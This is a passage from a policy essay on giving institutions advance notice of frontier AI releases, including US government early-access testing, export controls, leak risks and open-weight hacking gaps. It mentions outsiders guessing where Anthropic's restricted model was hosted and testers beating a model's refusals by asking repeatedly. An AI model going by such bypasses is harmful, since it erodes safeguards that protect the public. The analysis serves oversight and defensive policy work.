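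The researchers estimated that a coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. The cost is low because each report would describe a capability, not every flaw a model finds. An office of that size could have spread the news about Mythos, but it could not have sorted the thousands of flaws the model found.

The proposal would not have helped schools or courts, because its suggested working groups include no education department or court body. It would have given OpenAI no reason to report in 2022 that its chatbot could write passable essays. The researchers kept the scheme narrow because they feared that an office taking reports on every kind of AI risk would be too slow in an emergency.

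*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sharing information with more people. Governments would learn about models still in training, while other developers and independent experts would learn only about risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive those of others. The independent experts could in principle include someone who understands schools, but each would need very good information security, which few education researchers have.

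### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and signed his own on 2 June 2026. The new order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to those models.

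Under the order, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as access up to 30 days before release, but the public may get the model much later than the partners do. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 February and release it publicly on 1 March, the government could have it from 2 January. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could take part and give the government only a few days. The order sets no minimum for how long partners have the model before the public does.

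An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The White House withdrew it on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle. The resulting system differs from the 2024 proposal in several ways.

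| | 2024 proposal | American system in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, preferably by law, and also outside testers and whistleblowers | Developers that choose to |
| Who receives the reports | One coordinating office | An NSA-led group for new models, and Gold Eagle for software flaws |
| Dangers covered | Hacking, weapons, manipulation and AI systems that act on their own | Hacking |
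| Who hears next | Groups of agencies, companies and others for each type of danger | "Trusted partners" that developers choose with the government |
| Rules | Common standards for what to report and when to act | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |

The order's narrow focus on hacking matters most for this comparison. A model that was very good at designing poisons but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the order would give its developer no reason to tell anyone about it.

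The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists other ways the scheme could fail. Major developers might not take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. Earlier agreements had given a federal agency access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, but did not include every leading developer.

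### Export controls and GPT-5.6

The government soon went beyond voluntary review. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models three days after releasing them and restored them on 1 July. Companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost it for at least two weeks, so the intervention also delayed some defenders.

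OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". By 8 July the administration had approved a wider launch. The limited release gave schools, banks and everyone else up to 12 days' warning of the wider launch, but no date to plan around.

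In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The order itself rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a new law or an existing legal power, and the order cites no such power. However, export controls already have a legal basis, and the Commerce Department did not need the order to use them.

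Conner seems right about the effect on developers. A company that expects the government to pull its model after release has a strong reason to ask first, whatever the process is called in the order. He also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was harsher. It called the system "arbitrary" and suggested that the real motive was the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, though the public evidence doesn't settle whether it was.

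The secrecy is probably a bigger problem for affected institutions than the legal label. The administration reportedly finished the framework for early access in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

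The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, but less reason to hide how an organisation can become a trusted partner. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to one political party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. Publishing the list of partners, or at least the criteria for choosing them, would make such favouritism much easier to detect.

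### Does the warning reach anyone else?

The government has no clear way to pass what it learns about a model to the institutions the model might affect. The order allows officials to share the results of the hacking tests with AI developers and researchers, but mentions no one else. Gold Eagle handles flaws and repairs, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the early-access framework as a separate project. If the NSA found that a new model could defeat a common security check, the order would not require it to warn the hospitals that rely on that check.

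Another part of the order tells CISA to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for critical organisations, "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". These tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate. Helping small organisations like these is sensible, because they were largely missing from the first Glasswing group. Nobody seems to have published how many have received a model this way.

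The order doesn't mention schools or courts. Many school districts and state courts would probably qualify as "State and local authorities", but the order offers help protecting their computers from hackers. That help would not include warning a superintendent that a new model could do most of the homework, or a judge that forged recordings had become much cheaper to make.

Gold Eagle could still help any organisation with software to repair. The White House launched it on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and CyberScoop reported that it was already receiving information on flaws and deciding which repairs were most urgent. The White House also promised that it would reduce duplicate searches and pass advice on repairs to defenders in government and business, according to the announcement quoted in Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

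Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, but they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to repair first. This would be useful because Glasswing created a backlog of repairs.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix a flaw. When it launched, the White House had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for 2027 funding for it.

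Banks may also be reluctant to contribute. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer says that a bank that reports its flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The worry is understandable, since the Treasury is involved in Gold Eagle and one of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of the Treasury. The 2024 researchers had noticed the same difficulty. They saw NIST as an attractive home for their coordinator partly because it isn't a regulator, so companies might be less afraid to talk to it.

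Collecting reports in one place also creates a target, as the Congressional Research Service warned in July. In December, leaders of four financial regulators told a House committee that they were being "vigilant" after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). Even if the breach did not involve Gold Eagle, it would give a bank reason to hesitate before sending the Treasury a list of its unrepaired flaws.

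### The cryptography findings

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

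The New York Times had reported days earlier that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies may have refused the request, or they may still have been discussing it.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume the discovery of such weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival's model can find the same weakness, a pause mainly stops the people who would have reported it.

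This is a strong argument against a long pause, especially since rivals seem to have caught up with Mythos quickly, but it is weaker against a short one. If only two or three companies can find these weaknesses today, a few months' delay might let defenders prepare replacements before more are found. But replacing a widely used method often takes years. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a piece of data, was weaker than it should have been, and the main web browsers didn't stop trusting it for websites until 2017.

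Encryption is slow to replace, which is another reason to give early warning to the organisations that must do the work. A government can't do it alone. Standards bodies have to choose new methods, software makers have to build them in, and banks and hospitals have to install them. Many of these organisations are outside the United States. The companies reduced the risk of a leak by restricting the details, but these organisations will eventually need at least some of those details.

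The NSA is also an awkward first recipient because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a weakness that everyone repairs is no longer useful for spying. No public evidence shows that the agency wants to preserve these weaknesses, and its reported request to limit the research would make sense for defensive reasons alone. A fixed publication date like Project Zero's would help prevent a recipient from delaying disclosure, but none seems to apply here.

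### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to warn a school, court, hospital or bank before a release. The table covers the laws that come closest. The New York dates and penalties come from The Paypers, a trade publication, which reported them in November. The description of the Illinois audit rule comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Who must hear before release |
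|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Protect whistleblowers. | No one. The report on a new model can appear on the day of release. |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. | No affected institution |
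| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No affected institution |
| The European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and give technical information to companies that build the model into their products | The European Commission, in many cases |

Under the European law, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, a set amount of computing power in training. The notice will often come before release, but it concerns the model's size, not which institutions the model might disrupt, and the Commission has no duty to pass a warning on to hospitals or schools.

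Companies that build a model into their own products have a right to technical information because they are the developer's customers, but a school whose pupils use the same model at home does not.

Incident reports come too late to count as advance notice, though a fast report of harm at one hospital could help others. Published safety frameworks can show a bank what a developer tests for and how it would respond to a dangerous result, but they rarely give release dates.

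The AI Act contains one duty to warn the people a system will affect. From December 2027, an employer that plans to use a high-risk AI system at work must first tell the affected workers and their representatives. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which knows who its workers are. A developer releasing a general-purpose chatbot could not list everyone the chatbot would affect.

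The state laws also leave out many smaller companies, since New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and California's covers only very large models. Some of the cases in which a warning would have helped most involved smaller companies and smaller models. ElevenLabs, for example, was a young company in 2023, and its voice cloning tool needed far less computing power than a frontier model.

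## When notice helps, and what leaks and favouritism cost

Lead times in this table run from the first notice to the public release, or to the day the public learned of the flaw or figure.

| Case | Recipients | Lead time | Remedy they had | Leak | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Chip makers, then large software companies | Up to seven months | Software updates | Outsiders guessed, and the news came out six days early | The US government |
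| British statistics, until 2017 | Ministers and officials | 24 hours | None needed | Market prices suggest leaks | Parliament, the public and most traders |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Nobody | None | New homework rules, but no quick change to state exams or court rules | None | Schools, courts and freelance websites |
| DNA screening, 2023–24 | Two DNA makers and the toolmakers, then a trade body | 14 months, then about five | Software updates | None known | Companies that don't screen orders |
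| Voice Engine, 2024 | Everyone | No date set | A second identity check | Impossible, because the warning was public | Nobody, though banks could not test the tool |
| SharePoint, 2025 | About 80 security companies | 14 days | Rules that block attacks | Suspected | Organisations that run SharePoint |
| Chrome's "homework help" button, 2025 | Nobody | None | Locked-down browsers and classroom tests | None | Schools and makers of course software |
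| Sora 2, 2025 | Some talent agencies and studios | About eight days at most | Opting out character by character | To a newspaper, a day before release | Small copyright owners |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | 63 days or more, then seven | Software repairs | Twice | The Federal Reserve, most European banks and many small organisations |

The DNA warning probably did the most good for the least trouble. The recipients owned the software that had failed, a trade body could reach much of the rest of the industry, and the companies had months to install the fix. The less useful notices usually lacked at least one of these advantages.

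Project Glasswing suggests that the value of notice depends heavily on who controls the remedy. Companies repaired their own products quickly, while open-source maintainers, who had to check outside reports, fell far behind. The studios that heard about Sora 2 could use a remedy only in the form OpenAI would accept. Banks had full control of theirs, yet some still relied on voice checks two years after OpenAI's warning, which came with no deadline or demonstration.

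A long lead time is useful only if it suits what the recipients have to do. After seven months' notice of Meltdown and Spectre, some updates were still faulty, and the secret had leaked early. British ministers received inflation figures only a day ahead, but they had nothing to repair, and a day was ample time for someone to trade on the news.

These cases probably make notice look worse than it is, because leaks and quarrels get reported, while a private warning that worked may never become public.

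### The chance of a leak

By CERT/CC's formula, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that any one recipient leaks. CERT/CC's example sets *p* at one in a thousand, which may suit a confidential email between security specialists. A developer that lets recipients use a model every day should probably plan for a higher rate, such as one in a hundred.

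| Recipients | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.001 | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 makers of course software | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50 organisations, like the first Glasswing group | 5% | 39% |
| 200 organisations, like Glasswing after June | 18% | 87% |
| 13,000 American school districts | Practically certain | Practically certain |

Even at the lower rate, the chance that all 13,000 districts would keep the secret is about two in a million. Warning the fifty state education departments instead would carry the same risk of a leak as warning the first Glasswing group. But each department would have to tell its districts before any school could act, and the secret would not last long after that.

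Counting organisations rather than people may also understate the risk of a leak. After outsiders got into Mythos Preview, the security executive David Lindner said that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). If 2,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be 86%. To keep it below 10%, each person's chance would have to be below about one in 19,000.

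The outsiders don't seem to have got in through a recipient, however. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reported that they belonged to a private Discord group and that one worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used details of Anthropic's past practices, leaked from another company, to guess where the model was. They got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and still had access about two weeks later. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that this put them ahead of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

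The earlier leak, of a draft announcement, was also Anthropic's own mistake. A shorter list of recipients would not have prevented either leak, so a developer that uses the formula should count itself and its suppliers in *n*.

### What a leak would cost

Whether a leak is worth risking depends on how much damage it would do as well as how likely it is. Leaking an unfixed software flaw is very dangerous, because an attacker can use it that day on every machine that runs the program. Leaking access to a model that finds flaws can be worse, because the intruder can look for new ones. The developer can cut off that access, but nobody can take back a leaked file of redesigned toxins.

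A leak about a forthcoming product mostly has financial effects, as the Mythos draft did in March. A leaked document describing a weakness in a bank's systems would harm the bank more than one describing AI's ability to copy voices, which criminals already know about.

Courts are somewhere in between. A detailed account of a new way to fake recordings could give a few litigants ideas before judges had heard of it. But those litigants would still need the tool, and a warning that left out the method would be of little use to them.

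Knowing that a chatbot can write essays doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. Suppose OpenAI had written to every American school district in October 2022 and a newspaper had printed the letter the next day. Pupils could not have used the chatbot until its release, and schools that had missed the letter would have learned what was coming. The leak would have hurt mainly OpenAI, whose rivals might have hurried out their own products. Someone might also have bet on the release date. An embargo on such a letter would therefore protect the developer more than the schools, and a developer willing to give up the surprise could publish the letter.

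The Sora 2 leak even helped small copyright owners, who got a day's warning instead of none.

### Gradual release to everyone

OpenAI tries to prepare society for more capable AI by releasing systems to the public step by step, so that everyone adapts together. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains how the company came to favour this "iterative deployment". The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than humans, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise for the jump is to treat today's weaker systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back GPT-2.

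OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks people learn to make the next one safe by using the current one. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In an earlier essay on planning for AGI, it argued that a gradual transition also gives people and institutions time to understand the systems and decide what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

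Public release favours nobody and leaves nothing to leak. It also lets people learn by using the system, which a letter can't do. New York's school officials changed their minds about ChatGPT partly because their own teachers had used it.

The weakness of releasing models in steps is that a release the developer considers minor can be a major change for an institution. OpenAI described ChatGPT at its launch as the latest step in its iterative deployment and a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model. The company's researchers saw little new in it. But most schools had not noticed the previous steps, and they suddenly had to deal with a free program that any pupil could ask for an essay.

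Lessons from a gradual release may also stay with the developer. In July, OpenAI revealed that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that its tests had not caught. The company wrote new tests based on those failures, then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that cautious use reveals faults in a model, but it is little help in judging whether a school or a bank adapts faster when releases come in steps.

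Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought its account of iterative deployment subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The history of GPT-2 partly supports him. OpenAI now cites that model as an example of its old, cautious approach, but it released GPT-2 in stages, about as gradually as a model can be released.

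OpenAI says it may limit a very risky system to trusted users, or release tools the AI has made instead of the AI itself. By 2026 it was restricting its strongest hacking models to vetted users. Its disagreement with advocates of private warning is therefore mostly about ordinary releases, such as a better chatbot, where it expects people to learn from public use.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, is more interested in the time before a dangerous ability becomes common. The first model with such an ability is expensive to train, but copying the ability soon gets much cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

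She concludes that governments cannot keep a given AI capability away from terrorists indefinitely without watching more and more people. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, and were enforceable partly because bomb makers need enriched uranium.

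Toner therefore wants to use the delay well instead of trying to make it permanent. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen this period by restricting a new model for a while, which delays when everyone has the ability. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the ability sooner, so that preparation starts earlier.

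Toner suggests that during the buffer, governments could teach the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure what to expect and help them rework their defences. Software makers could build the newest models into security products before attackers have similar ones. For biological threats, she mentions screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. They are possible steps in the cycle of preparation that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

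Most of this doesn't require a secret list of recipients, since a water company can train its staff just as well after a public warning as after a private one. Early access to a model like Mythos is one good use of the buffer, but private warning is a small part of Toner's plan.

Toner was writing about hackers and terrorists, and her idea needs adjusting for schools. A developer can sell a model while blocking requests for help with hacking, so defenders keep some advantage until a similar model without those safeguards appears. OpenAI did not block pupils from asking ChatGPT for essays, so the schools' buffer ended on the day of its release. Only a forecast, advance notice or a delayed release could have given schools more time.

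Toner admits her strategy may fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, the buffer for any one threat might be too short, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks making the most of each buffer is better than trying to clamp down on access.

### How long a lead lasts

The main objection to delaying a release to give notice is that rivals will soon release something similar. A lead over a competitor can be very short. By 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and judged it comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reported that it did slightly better on separate expert-level tasks. On Epoch AI's index of exploit tests, however,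 Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so the size of the lead depends on the test.

Criminals are more likely to benefit from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI, found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

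AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks and also simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The gap was about four months on the short tasks and close to seven on the long attacks, though AISI trusts the second result less because there were fewer simulations than short tasks. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again a few times.

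Other measurements give similar or shorter gaps:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months before.
- Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been about four months behind in general ability since January.
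- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index to find the first public closed model that had matched each open-weight one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open-weight model had replaced it.

Raschka's index covers general ability, so his shorter figure doesn't necessarily mean that hackers are only two months behind. The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Similarly, Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 on one test of finding known flaws, while Epoch AI's broader index placed it well behind.

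Open-weight models will probably take four to seven months to catch up in hacking. Counting from 7 April, anyone would be able to download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview between August and early November 2026. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos made, so the delay could be longer.

That much notice is enough for some recipients but useless to others. The table compares it with how long recipients have taken to act in practice.

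| Who has to act | Time they have needed | Would four to seven months be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Software companies | Under 90 days for most flaws | Usually |
| Makers of DNA screening software | A week or two to fix the ricin problem, about nine months for a broader fix | For the urgent part |
| Open-source maintainers | About two weeks for a serious flaw, but over three years for the present backlog | Only for the worst flaws |
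| Large euro-area banks | 207 days from the Treasury's warning until their action plans were due | For plans, but probably not for replacing old systems |
| School districts | More than three years to train just over half of teachers | No |
| Federal courts | Well over five years for a new rule on AI evidence | No |

The objection about rivals is therefore strongest against asking a developer to wait for schools or courts. If one developer postponed a chatbot by three months, another would probably release a similar one in the meantime, and the schools would gain almost nothing. The objection is much weaker against warning software companies, which can use even a few weeks' notice.

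It is also an argument against delaying a release, not against giving notice. A developer can describe what the next generation of models will be able to do without naming its own product or date. The warning remains useful even if a rival releases first, and publishing it early has little downside for the developer beyond revealing some of its progress.

Advance notice can help maintainers find and fix a flaw first, but that is of little use to people who get the update a month later. Maintainers often publish a fix before the updated program reaches everyone's computers, and this delay has become more dangerous for users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases. Each attack needed a single click from the victim and cost the researchers roughly $1,000 to create.

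A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The US government's voluntary review scheme for new models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones, so no one has to warn hospitals about them through that scheme.

Open weights also help some defenders whom developers leave off their lists. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach, American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used the previous GLM model instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a small water company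 could afford to test its own systems if it had someone who knew how.

### Making notice fairer

Developers could publish the criteria they use to choose recipients without weakening secrecy, because the criteria reveal no flaw. Reasonable criteria would be whether an organisation can repair something, whether it can keep a secret, and how many others depend on it. For example, CERT/CC says it is especially useful to warn a service provider early if a flaw could damage the systems that deliver the repair to everyone else.

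But criteria are of little use unless excluded organisations can appeal to someone other than the developer. The Federal Reserve would surely have met Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could harm, yet it was still asking for access to Mythos in July. Governments would not be ideal judges of appeals either, because they had their own reasons for limiting access to the model.

Telling all the competitors in a sector on the same day often adds little risk of a leak. If Anthropic had given Mythos to the six largest American banks at once instead of starting with one or two, then even if each bank had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak from the group would have been about 6%. Google could have told the main makers of course software about its Chrome button at the same time, with little risk. Securities law already requires something like this when a company tells investors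 news about itself.

Telling everyone at once doesn't work when one recipient has to act before another can. Arm had to tell the companies that design their own chips before those that only manufacture finished designs. Unequal notice is easier to accept when those told later lose nothing by waiting. The DNA team told two companies nine months before it told the rest of the trade body, and the other members were grateful, probably because they got the warning and the fix together.

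Associations can reach many institutions with one message. If OpenAI had briefed an association representing all the talent agencies on Sora 2, the agencies would at least have heard the same account of the policy. An association can also ask questions that no single school or small bank has the staff to ask.

A warning sent through an association does not reach people outside it, such as DNA companies that refuse to screen orders, independent cartoonists and people who go to court without a lawyer. An association also cannot prepare its members while keeping the warning secret. It could spend two weeks drafting advice for schools in confidence, but it would have to publish the advice before any teacher could use it. This arrangement is sensible if the developer accepts that secrecy ends when the advice is published, rather than on release day.

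The most promising remedy is to warn everyone in general terms and give the dangerous details only to those who need them. Z.ai did this on 14 August, when it announced that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Anyone could start preparing on the day of the announcement, and a leak could have revealed only the restricted part.

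Two weeks was too short, though. An open-source maintainer needs about that long on average to fix one serious flaw, and Z.ai said its models had already found more than a thousand. Z.ai also admitted that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. A closed model's developer can extend a delay if repairs take longer than expected, or withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw downloaded weights. A developer planning an open release therefore has more reason to wait.

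A general warning is also easy to ignore. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Everyone heard the warning at the same time, which was fair, but a hospital manager could not tell from it what to do. OpenAI's 2024 advice to banks was much more specific but still had little visible effect.

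A general warning would work better with a date, an example of the problem and a few precautions suited to the institution. For schools, that might be a sample essay by the new model and a suggestion to move some coursework into the classroom. None of this needs to be secret, so schools don't need the restricted part of the arrangement. For banks, the public part could describe the kind of attack, and the restricted part could list weaknesses in particular software, which only the bank and its supplier need to see.
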